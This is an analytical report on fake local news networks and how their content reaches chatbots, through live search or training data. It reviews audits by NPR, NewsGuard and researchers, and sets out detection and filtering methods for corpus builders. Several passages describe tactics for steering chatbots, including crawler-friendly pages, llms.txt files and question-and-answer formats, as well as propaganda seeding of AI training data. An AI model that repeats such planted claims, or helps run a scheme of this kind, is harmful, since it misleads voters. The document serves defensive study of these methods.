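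Balanced data does not guarantee balanced output. Before fine-tuning, Tam's model could write as an opponent of public health insurance or as a supporter of abortion rights, depending on the prompt, and had not settled on a moderate position. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, an equal mix of left, centre and right articles increased GPT-2's right-leaning output. None of these studies trained a model on articles from opposing fake local networks.

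The networks also differ in size, but the number of sites is a poor measure of how much political writing they publish. Most of the Timpone network's stories are not political, while all 16 stories on the Kalamazoo Beacon promoted one Democrat. The Timpone network's human-written stories can be just as narrowly focused, and most of them were about election fraud in the weeks after the 2020 election. The people in a network's political stories therefore have reason for concern even when those stories are a small share of its text.

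### What slanted outlets leave out

Omission is the hardest of these effects to detect. In the county race, a model might summarize both candidates accurately and politely but leave out the opponent's contract. A test for hostile wording would miss the omission, and fine-tuning the model to be even-handed cannot supply a fact that no page in its training data reports.

The Chinese government can both add scripted articles and censor critical ones. Waight and colleagues consider both important, but their Llama experiment only added text, so it does not measure the effect of censorship alone. An American partisan network cannot delete a newspaper's investigation, but if the newspaper has closed, the investigation may never be written, and if it blocks Common Crawl's crawler, the investigation may never reach the corpus. In either case, the corpus would contain only the partisan site's version.

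A researcher could measure this with the articles behind NELA-PS. For counties that have both a real newspaper and a pink slime site, the researcher would list the political events that both outlets covered and those that only the newspaper covered. One model would train on articles from both outlets and another on articles from only the pink slime site. If the second model did about as well as the first on the shared events but failed on the others, the difference would show how much it had lost because the site didn't cover those events.

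## Whether chatbots that repeat these sites learned from them

Journalists and researchers often look for contaminated training data by asking chatbots questions and counting the false answers. Suppose a chatbot says a county commissioner took money from a drainage contractor, a story that only a fake local news site has published. The model may have learned the story in training, or found it through live search while answering. The user may have suggested it by asking why the commissioner took the money. The model may also have guessed and matched the site's story by chance. The answer can look the same in all four cases, but only the first involves contaminated training data.

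### How to tell learning from searching

The easiest clue is whether the chatbot's answer links to the fake site. If it does, the chatbot probably found the site through live search. But Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their own answers, so a link does not prove that the claim came from the linked page. A missing link also does not prove that the model learned the claim in training.

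A model cannot have learned from a site that did not exist at its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the site is older than the cutoff, the model may have learned from it. In either case, the site may have copied the claim from an older page that the model did learn from.

A researcher can learn more by switching off the chatbot's web search. If the chatbot then stops repeating the claim, it was probably getting it from the web. If it continues, it may have learned the claim in training, or it may agree with whatever a question suggests. To distinguish between these explanations, the researcher can also test the chatbot on a matching set of false claims that nobody has published. If it accepts 12% of the fake site's claims and 10% of the unpublished ones, most of its errors don't come from the site. If the figures are 40% and 10%, it has probably learned some of the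 claims, either from the site or from copies of its articles.

Direct questions do not reveal claims that a model has stored but cannot recall. Completion tests like the DFRLab's, in which a model continues an article from its opening sentence, can find some of these claims. These tests require access to the base model (the version without fine-tuning), which OpenAI and Google do not offer for the current ChatGPT and Gemini models.

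### The network of 37 sites

NPR's test of October 2026 is the most direct evidence of how current chatbots treat fake local news sites. When ChatGPT praised Sean McCann's affordability plan, it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, one of a group of 37 websites identified by the security firm VisionHeight. The sites promote candidates, mostly Democrats, for federal, state and local office. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), all 37 were set up on 15 September 2026, and 36 of them were registered within eight minutes.

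Ten of the sites present themselves as local news, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each candidate carries opinion articles urging people to vote for them. VisionHeight suspects that the operator used AI to fill out the material, because the articles appeared in large batches. NPR could not find the operator. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee and JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates, denied involvement.

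The operator seems to have had chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many articles are written as questions and answers. Every site also has an llms.txt file, which lists its articles in plain text for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 such files, few compared with the 36.8 million domains in its November 2025 crawl. A plugin had produced two thirds of the files, so having one is weak evidence of a plan to influence chatbots. The crawler permissions and the question-and-answer format make such a plan more likely.

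NPR wrote 37 questions and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search each one once on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Seventeen cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and two cited the network's state-level sites. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates covered by the Wolverine State Report, ChatGPT cited that site every time. Gemini never cited the network, although it declined to answer seven questions. None of the sites appeared on the first page of Google's search results or in the AI summaries above them.

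ChatGPT is very unlikely to have learned this material in pretraining, because the sites were only five weeks old. The links it gave also suggest that it used live search. The test therefore measures how ChatGPT's search chose its sources, and does not show what any model had learned about these candidates from older pages.

Google's better result may be partly due to a correction. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on the first page of Google results, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action".

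OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts on problems brought to its attention. NPR then asked ChatGPT one question five more times. It cited the Beacon every time but only sometimes called McCann's plan the most detailed. Bot Mutiny says it is unclear what OpenAI has changed.

NPR counted citations but did not count false statements. Most of the 37 sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records, so an answer that cites them may be accurate. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to tailor their message to chatbots, but that campaigns become deceptive when they pretend to be news outlets.

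### NewsGuard's audits

Two years earlier, NewsGuard had tested chatbots on 19 false stories from John Mark Dougan's network of fake local news sites, using three prompts for each story (Sadeghi 2024, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*). One was a neutral question about the story, another was a question that treated the story as true, and the third was an instruction to produce disinformation.

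Ten chatbots each received all 57 prompts. Of their 570 answers, 152 stated the false story as fact and 29 repeated it with a warning. NewsGuard combined these two counts to get its headline figure of 32%. The chatbots debunked the story in 245 answers and gave no real answer in 144.

Prompts that request disinformation test whether a chatbot will help a propagandist, regardless of what it learned in training. In one case, NewsGuard told the ten chatbots that they worked for a local news website and asked for the title and summary of an article about a whistleblower who had exposed a Ukrainian troll factory. Eight complied. If eight had complied for each of the 19 stories, they would have produced 152 false answers, which equals the audit's total number of answers that stated a story as fact. The true split between prompt types must be different, because some chatbots also repeated stories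 in reply to neutral questions, but NewsGuard did not publish separate rates.

Some of the examples suggest that chatbots found the sites through live search. Several chatbots cited articles on FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org for a story that a Secret Service agent had found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home. The Secret Service has no record of the agent.

A model trained on text about the Houston Post, a real twentieth-century newspaper, might treat HoustonPost.org as reliable even if it had never trained on the imitation's pages. One chatbot called an article from "The Houston Post" a "credible news report". NewsGuard published only combined results for the ten chatbots. Separate results might have helped to distinguish the effects of training from those of web search, since one of the ten, Anthropic's Claude, could not yet search the web.

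The March 2025 audit tested ten leading chatbots on claims spread by the Pravda network, most of whose sites do not pose as local newspapers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of answers, sometimes while citing the misleading sites, and were inconclusive in 18%.

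Dougan told a conference in Moscow that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez say the audit validated this promise. But the audit showed that chatbots repeated the narratives, which could happen through live search without any change to a model. A more careful article in Lawfare distinguishes deliberate grooming from cases where fringe sites repeat a story so widely that it appears in search results.

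NewsGuard's regular audits cover false claims in the news generally, and their results change too quickly for training to be the main cause. In the *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of answers that were false or missing fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The companies behind the 11 chatbots are unlikely to have retrained their models enough in a month to cause that drop. A different set of claims or different search results is a more likely explanation.

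The yearly trend has a similar problem. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of questions that drew false answers rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. But chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, according to NewsGuard figures quoted in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). About 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 were therefore false. At that error rate, answering every question would have raised the 2024 figure from 18% to 26%, so the end of refusals accounts for roughly half the rise.

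Tests in 2026 gave mixed results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January, 11 chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a test, designed with NewsGuard's researchers, that used 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution. All the narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so many were probably too new for the models to have learned in pretraining.

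### Why another audit found far fewer false answers

Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard published its Pravda audit. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok the same 13 questions in four separate sessions per chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

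| Test | What the chatbots received | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, June 2024 | Neutral, leading and malicious prompts about Dougan's stories | 32%, or 27% without those that carried a warning |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Prompts about claims spread by Pravda | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Yes-or-no questions about pro-Kremlin claims | 5% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025, Claude only | 45 prompts about claims spread by Pravda | 7% |

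The subjects of the questions explain little of the gap. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five came from NewsGuard's own audit, and the other five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. Even if all 21 false answers came from these ten harder questions, the false-answer rate on them would be only 6.6%.

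The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources, which invites a chatbot to check the claim. They did not use leading questions or ask for propaganda, and they fault NewsGuard for using prompts designed to evade safety filters.

The scoring method widens the gap, because the researchers counted an answer as false only if it confirmed the claim. NewsGuard published the numbers for its 2024 audit, and leaving out answers with a warning lowers that audit's rate by five percentage points. The choice of chatbots also matters, since Claude's rate was 7%. The companies may also have corrected some answers after the publicity in March.

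Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on many kinds of question. In their test, chatbots cited it only on narrow questions that few reliable sources covered, which fits a data void. This is good evidence about search but weak evidence about training. Models do not normally cite what they learned in training, and planted pages should have the most influence on poorly covered subjects whether a chatbot finds them by search or learns from them.

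Alyukov and colleagues' results leave some false answers unexplained. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited it. Gemini could have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. The researchers doubt that guessing was the main cause, because several chatbots made the same mistakes. But that could also happen if the models were trained on the same web pages, and two models can easily guess the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

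A data void can close once reliable sources cover the subject. In an informal retest in November 2025, UTS (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers. Fact-checkers are much less likely to examine claims about a Michigan city council candidate, and in that case ChatGPT relied on the Wolverine State Report every time.

### Whether search results can end up in later training

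Even if a chatbot found a claim only through live search, its answer could still bring the claim into a later model's training data. A user might paste the answer into a blog, or an AI content farm might use it in an article that a crawler then collects. Some AI companies also train on users' conversations. In each case the claim could lose its link to the fake site, so a developer who blocked the site's domain would miss it. Quality classifiers that favour chatbot-style text, such as DCLM's, might be more likely to keep a published answer than other text.

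Researchers have documented only the first steps of this process. The DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found Pravda links on Wikipedia, in chatbots' answers and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. The links and claims have therefore spread to places that crawlers or AI companies may collect from. No published study seems to have followed a claim from a fake local news site through a chatbot's saved answer into the training data of a later model. Sadeghi wrote in 2024 of a cycle in which AI platforms generate, repeat and validate falsehoods, but the audit did not examine training data.

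The 37 sites would make a good test case because their pages did not exist before 15 September 2026. A researcher could save the articles now, pick out details that appear nowhere else, and ask later models about them with search switched off. Putting the same questions to models with an earlier training cutoff would show how often a model can guess the details. If a later model did better, the researcher could look for copies of the articles on other sites, but the better score alone would not show whether the model had learned from the original pages, a copy or a saved conversation.

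## Recognising machine-written articles by their text

If a developer could recognise AI-written articles by their wording, it could filter them out without a list of fake local news sites. The usual quality classifiers are not designed to detect AI writing. The best specialised detectors now seldom mistake human writing for AI writing, but they often miss articles that AI has reworded.

### How detectors and watermarks work

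Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads the article and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Suppose it gives four words in a row the probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the fourth root of 64, about 2.8, is the text's perplexity. If a reporter had chosen two less likely words, with probabilities of 1/20 and 1/40 in place of one 1/2 and one 1/4, the perplexity would be about 8.9. AI text usually scores lower than human text because models favour likely words. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero also looks at how much the predictability varies within a text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) explains that Binoculars, a free detector, compares the calculations of two language models. The paper describes all three detectors discussed here.

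Pangram, the third of them, is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. If the AI articles in its training data often end by praising a council's commitment to transparency and the human ones rarely do, it will treat such an ending as a sign of AI. It combines many such clues, most of them weaker. A new model that writes differently can make some of them useless.

A watermark is a pattern that an AI company adds while its model is writing. In one method, which *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) describes, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model a little more likely to choose green tokens. If the lists are equally long, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. Suppose an article contains 140. The standard test gives

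*z* = (140 − 100)/√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 5.7

An unwatermarked text would reach that score by chance about one time in 100 million. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that the lists depend on a secret key. Without that key, a corpus builder cannot count the green tokens.

Watermarks are becoming more common because the EU's AI Act now requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones. Anthropic marks text from newly launched Claude models wherever people use them. It has promised a tool for detecting its watermark, but had not explained how the tool would work when IT Brief Australia reported on the plan. In October, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company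 would extend its marking to text in the EU.

To filter articles by watermark, a developer would need a detection tool from every major AI company, and each tool would have to handle billions of pages. The filter would still miss machine-written articles that predate watermarking and those from openly available models that add no watermark, so a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the article.

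### A classifier trained on pink slime

In *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025), Shahriar, Ayoobi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pink slime from real local news. They drew 40,000 pink slime articles at random from the NELA-PS dataset and had 9,473 left after removing near-duplicates and unusable entries. For comparison, they used 10,000 articles from legitimate local outlets.

| Trait | Pink slime | Local news |
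|---|---|---|
| Sentences per article | 8.8 | 23.0 |
| Share of simple sentences | 60.1% | 44.3% |
| Adjectives per 1,000 words | 75 | 65 |
| Vocabulary richness | 7.26 | 10.16 |

Vocabulary richness here is the number of different words divided by the square root of the total number of words. An article of 134 words, the average length in NELA-PS, scores 7.26 if it contains 84 different words. Longer articles tend to score higher, so part of the gap is probably due to length.

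The best classifier was a version of BERT, an older language model from Google, which reached an F1-score of 89. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged articles that really are pink slime, with recall (*R*), the share of pink slime articles that the classifier flags:

*F*1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose a test contains 100 pink slime articles and 100 real ones. If the classifier flags 90 of the first group and 12 of the second, its precision is 88% and its recall is 90%, which gives an F1 of 89%. Because many template stories still resembled one another, Shahriar and colleagues put each group of similar articles entirely into either the training data or the test, so that the classifier could not succeed just by recognising a template it had already seen.

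They then had language models rewrite the pink slime articles to resemble better journalism, and left the real articles unchanged. The F1-score fell to 61–69 for rewrites by small open models, to 50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 48 for GPT-4o mini. In the example above, if there are still 12 false alarms, an F1 of 48 means the classifier catches only about 35 of the 100 pink slime articles.

Further training on rewritten articles brought the score back up to 74 or 75, but lowered it by one to three points on the original articles. Adding some of the original pink slime to this training limited the drop to one point. The rewriting models date from 2024, and the researchers did not test the retrained classifier on articles rewritten by a model that was not used in its training.

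Even the original score is too low for filtering a corpus. The classifier misclassified about one article in nine, so a developer who relied on it could discard a lot of real local reporting. Small newspapers also normally write council notes and sports results as short articles in simple sentences.

### Tests of current detectors

Commercial detectors do much better than open-source tools on human writing. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of a University of Chicago study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, reports near-zero error rates for Pangram, whereas open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found in a small check that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts.

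Larger tests from 2026 show where the remaining errors are. Epoch AI used human passages from before ChatGPT and passages from three recent models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite the abstracts of scientific papers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, combined 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction and other writing. One of their authors works for Pangram. The results for Pangram were:

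| Test | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | None from a short prompt, 10% when the model imitated an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% of fully AI-written texts |

Nakajima and Mizuno's test is the closest to what sites like the South Florida Standard do. Each model reduced a human-written abstract to its key points and then wrote a new version from them. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These figures may not hold for local news articles today, because the test used abstracts and Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026. But they show that a detector that works well on one model's text may work badly on another's.

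The same researchers trained their own detectors to find out why, setting each to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught more than 99% of Llama 4's rewrites, but one trained on all the models before Muse-Glimmer, including Llama 4, caught only 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Detection generally failed where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Together, 23 detectors, one for each model, caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

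General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine-written text too. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models one text at a time, without web access, and asked who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human ones. On 1,000 news articles newer than any of the models, the frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Nobody knows which of these articles were machine-written, so some of the disagreements may be Pangram's mistakes.

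### False alarms across a billion pages

If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, a developer who runs it on a billion of them will discard 10 million, more than the 7.9 million articles in NELA-PS. At the rate of one in 5,000 that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, the developer would discard 200,000. Even if a detector wrongly flags none of the 9,687 human-written texts in a test, its true error rate could still be about 0.03%, or 300,000 pages in a billion.

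A large corpus can spare 1% of its human-written pages if the losses are random, but they may not be. Nakajima and Mizuno cite evidence that detectors more often flag writing by people who use English as a second language. If a detector mistakes the style of a small paper's only reporter for AI, the corpus could lose most of what anyone has written about a county.

False alarms matter even more when the target is rare. Suppose a billion human-written pages are mixed with 100,000 from fake local news sites, and a detector removes every fake page but also 1% of the human-written ones. Only about 1% of the pages it removes would be fake local news.

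Cost is another obstacle. Desai and colleagues calculate that Pangram's standard price comes to $376 per 1,000 documents of average length in their collection, compared with $27 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A billion such documents would cost $376 million with Pangram or $27 million with GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer could probably negotiate a discount, or run a detector on its own computers. It could also score only a sample of pages from each site.

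### Scoring a whole site

Scoring several articles helps because a detector is unlikely to make the same mistake again and again by chance. Suppose it wrongly flags a share *e* of human articles, and a developer calls a site machine-written if the detector flags at least *k* of *n* articles. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm for the site is

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *e*ⁱ (1 − *e*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

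where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* articles from *n*. With an error rate of 1% and a rule that requires 8 flags out of 15, the result is less than one in a trillion.

Checking more pages of a real site helps, but it reduces false alarms far less than it would if the errors on each page were independent. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that runs Binoculars on 15 pages of a site and classifies the site by the spread of the scores. The system was tested on sites archived in 2014, which people must have written, and on copies of such sites in which AI had replaced the main text. With one page per site, it wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human sites and missed 15.2% of the AI ones. With 15 pages, the rates fell to 0.12% and 1.5%, making false alarms about six times rarer.

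Errors on pages from the same site are not independent, because the pages have a lot in common. The system built by He and Govindan wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible, since language models have seen the Bible so often in training that they find its wording predictable, and checking more of the site's pages does not help. It also flagged a shopping site because the same disclaimers were left in the text of its pages. A local paper that fills its site with standard legal notices could be wrongly flagged for either reason.

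A detector can also miss many related articles at once. After the website builder Wix changed its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan's system missed all 67 sites they made with it. Pangram correctly classified all 660 blog posts they sampled from those sites, but they estimate that using it on a large scale would cost over 300 times as much as Binoculars. Because their system can miss machine-written sites, their finding that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written is a minimum for the kind of site they could classify.

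A better rule for flagging sites can partly make up for a weak detector. If Pangram misses 79.8% of the articles on a site, it will flag at least 8 of 15 articles less than 1% of the time. A rule that requires only two flags would catch about 84% of such sites. With a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 per article, the two-flag rule would wrongly flag only about four human-written sites in a million. These figures again assume independent errors, so the real results would be worse.

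Such a low threshold is safe only if the developer is strict about what counts as a flag. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text as a mixture of human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting these mixed labels as AI use raised the detectors' false-alarm rates on essays written before ChatGPT.

Many fake local news sites are too small for this method, or their articles are too short. He and Govindan's system needs 15 pages with at least 200 tokens of English prose each, and only about 9% of the sites they sampled from Common Crawl had enough. The average article in NELA-PS has roughly 180 tokens. The Kalamazoo Beacon, with 16 stories, would barely qualify even if Common Crawl had saved every one.

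A site's average can also hide a change of owner or method. He and Govindan examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and 14% showed a clear shift towards machine-like scores. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1% showed one. A developer could use the date of the shift to keep the old reporting from a converted newspaper such as the Northeast Times and drop what came later.

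NewsGuard's analysts check the sites where Pangram's software finds a substantial portion of AI content, and remove false positives. People can recognise a Bible site or a repeated disclaimer at once. They can also check whether a site discloses its use of AI and whether its layout would mislead readers, which the software's score does not measure.

NewsGuard does not say in its announcement how large a "substantial portion" is or how many of the software's candidates its analysts reject, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's error rate. Human review is also slow. He and Govindan found 10,996 mostly machine-written sites in their samples alone. Confirming them all at 500 a month, the top of NewsGuard's range for new sites, would take 22 months, although most are probably not news sites.

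### Why AI authorship is the wrong target

Filtering with even a perfect AI detector would remove some genuine local news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the audit of 186,000 newspaper articles that Visokay and colleagues cite. Pangram classified 5.2% of them as AI-generated and another 4% as mixed. The share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones, so a filter based on these labels would remove proportionately more from small papers. It would also remove 31% of the non-English articles, most of which are in Spanish.

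Pangram employees co-wrote the study, but false alarms cannot explain much of the result. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 newspaper articles it flagged.

Developers have reason to be wary of articles flagged as AI-generated. Russell and colleagues checked 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found made-up or incorrect claims in 41, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human. In a separate sample of 200 flagged articles, 193 had no disclosure that AI had helped write them. A developer who removed all such text would raise the average accuracy of the local news in its training data, but might also remove the only account of a council vote in a county with one small newspaper.

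Meanwhile, the detector would keep human-written deceptive articles. People wrote the Timpone network's stories about election fraud after the 2020 election, two years before ChatGPT was released. The three fake-news classifiers that Shahriar and colleagues tried would also have missed most pink slime. Of the articles, 60% were not flagged as fake news by any of the classifiers, and only 7% were flagged by all three. The researchers did not check the facts in the articles, so these results are evidence about the articles' style rather than their accuracy.

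Asking where an article's content came from does not help much. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who wrote the words and who came up with the ideas. When a fake site has AI reword a newspaper's report, the ideas are human and the words are AI's, but the same is true when the newspaper's own reporter uses AI to polish a draft. Watermarks have this problem too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's mark if somebody used Claude to tidy or translate it.

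One newspaper in Russell and colleagues' sample, the Argonaut, consisted entirely of AI-written articles under the names of AI reporters. A real paper that relied heavily on AI could also have received a high score from Pangram. The researchers became suspicious of the Argonaut's newsroom when they searched for its staff and found no details about any of them.

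## Judging articles by their source

Evidence about the publisher can expose a fake local news site even if its articles read well. A developer can use that evidence to exclude sites or to favour publishers that prove who they are. The developer can instead keep every page, label each one with its source, and hope the model learns which sources to rely on.

### Excluding sites by list, server or date

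Four known cases show how differently the methods of exclusion work.

| Method | Metric Media | South Florida Standard | The 37 candidate sites | Northeast Times after its conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of known domains | Catches it | Catches it only after its exposure in May 2026 | Catches them only after their exposure in October 2026 | Catches it, but loses the old reporting too |
| Shared servers, code or registration dates | Catches it | Links it to two sister sites | Catches them | Probably misses it |
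| Only text from before ChatGPT | Misses the older articles | Catches it | Catches them | Catches the AI articles and keeps the old reporting |

Blocking sites by list takes the least work, since existing pipelines already block adult sites this way. Horne and Gruppi released their pink slime dataset with the name of each outlet, so a developer could drop all 1,093 outlets for free. NewsGuard charges for its list of AI content farms, which more than doubled in the year to March 2026.

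Any list of fake sites lags behind the new ones. If 400 appear each month and analysts take three months to find each one, about 1,200 are missing from the list at any time. This matters less for training than for live search, because a developer who trains a model in December can apply December's list to pages crawled in January. The greater weakness is that analysts may never find many of the sites.

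A list of domains also misses copies published on other domains. A developer could look for them by comparing a corpus with the full text of NELA-PS, but would have to exclude the articles that pink slime outlets copied from real local outlets and the Associated Press, so that the filter doesn't delete the originals.

Each entry on a list needs dates as well as a domain, because what a domain hosts can change. Payne reported that the South Florida Standard's address now leads to the investigation of the site, and a converted newspaper's address once led to real news. What a list includes also depends on the compiler's definition. NewsGuard's pink slime list includes States Newsroom, which has its own reporters, so a developer who blocked everything on the list would lose real coverage of state governments. A small outlet listed by mistake may never find out, and an operator whose site is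 listed can start again under a new name for about ten dollars.

Shared infrastructure can reveal sites that nobody has listed. Horne and Gruppi found 967 Metric Media outlets on five IP addresses, and 35 outlets of a related network, LGIS, on one. A developer who has confirmed one fake site could use these links to find most of the others in its network. Common Crawl keeps much of the evidence, because its archive records the server's address and the page's HTML, including any analytics codes. Public registries give each domain's registration date, and public logs of security certificates show which domains share a certificate.

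None of these signals is proof. People register many unrelated domains within minutes of one another, so the 37 candidate sites stand out only because their purpose and design also match. Real weeklies often belong to a chain or rent their websites from the same software company, so they can share servers too. Horne and Gruppi compared the output of real and pink slime outlets but not their servers, so nobody knows how many real newspapers this method would flag. The method is safest for finding candidates that a person then checks. Operators can respond by spreading their sites across hosting companies, which takes more work the more sites they have.

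A developer can filter by date without a list of sites, keeping only pages crawled before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crawl date is safer to use than the date on the page, which the site's operator controls. This cutoff excludes nearly all AI-written local news, but not the pink slime networks that already existed. It also removes four years of genuine reporting on council votes and court cases, including the last years of coverage from newspapers that have since closed.

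A milder rule would accept new pages from old domains but require more evidence for pages from domains registered since November 2022. It would stop the South Florida Standard and the 37 candidate sites. But it would burden many of the roughly 300 real outlets that have opened in the United States in five years, and it would let a converted newspaper through because the newspaper's domain is old.

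### Proof that a publisher is real

A developer could look for publishers that have proved they are genuine instead of looking for fakes. Under the Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard led by Reporters Without Borders, an outlet publishes details of its ownership, income and editorial rules, which an outside auditor can then check. An audit should exclude a site like the South Florida Standard, whose editor did not exist. It would be less likely to exclude a partisan outlet with real staff and a registered owner, because the standard covers how an outlet works, not whether each article is true.

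Trust.txt is much simpler. A publisher puts a small text file on its website that names the associations it belongs to, and each association publishes a file that names its members. Anyone can claim to belong to a state press association, so a developer should count the claim only if the association's file lists the publisher. Trust.txt costs a weekly almost nothing if it already belongs to an association. The associations have to keep their lists current, or a newspaper that has been converted into a fake news site will still be listed as a member.

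Content Credentials attach a signed record to content, using a technical standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies. In outline, the publisher's software computes a short code from the article and signs it with a secret key, and a reader's software recomputes the code and checks the signature. If anyone has changed a word, the codes no longer match. The signature shows who signed the text and that it is intact, but a fake newspaper can also sign stories it made up.

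This system is harder to apply to text than to photographs. A photograph can carry the record inside its file, but a corpus builder keeps only the words from a web page. Software can hide a record among the words as invisible characters, but ordinary cleaning may delete them. The developer would therefore have to check signatures before extracting the text and store the results separately.

If developers accepted only publishers with credentials, they would first lose weeklies with no time for an audit, newly founded outlets, and newspapers that closed before the schemes existed. In a county whose only paper had no credentials, the filter would remove both the fake pages and the real ones. Developers could instead use credentials as a preference. When deduplication finds the same article on a real site and a fake one, they could keep the confirmed publisher's copy rather than a random one.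 That would preserve the originals of some local articles that pink slime outlets copied, without excluding papers that lack credentials. It would do little about AI rewrites, which deduplication rarely matches with their originals.

Licensed archives can add real local reporting to the training data, which filtering can't do. Commercial databases hold the text of many local newspapers, including some that block crawlers or have closed, and developers who license them know exactly where each article came from. Adding real articles about a county lowers the share of fake ones, even if nobody identifies the fakes. But developers have to pay for these archives, which may not include the smallest papers and can't supply current reporting on counties that no longer have a reporter.

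### Labelling pages instead of removing them

Most training corpora record each page's web address, but the model normally sees only the text. A developer can put the domain at the start of each page, so that the error for a token *x*ₜ becomes

−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *d*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

where *d* is the domain. The developer usually leaves the label's own tokens out of the total error, so the model learns to use the label rather than to write it.

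Suppose ten pages from the real Gazette report that a drainage contract cost $2 million, and ten from a fake site report $5 million. Without source labels, the model's best prediction gives each figure a probability of one half. If each page is labeled with its domain, the model can learn to predict $2 million after the Gazette's domain and $5 million after the fake site's. But the labels don't teach it to favor the Gazette's figure when a user asks about the contract without naming a source.

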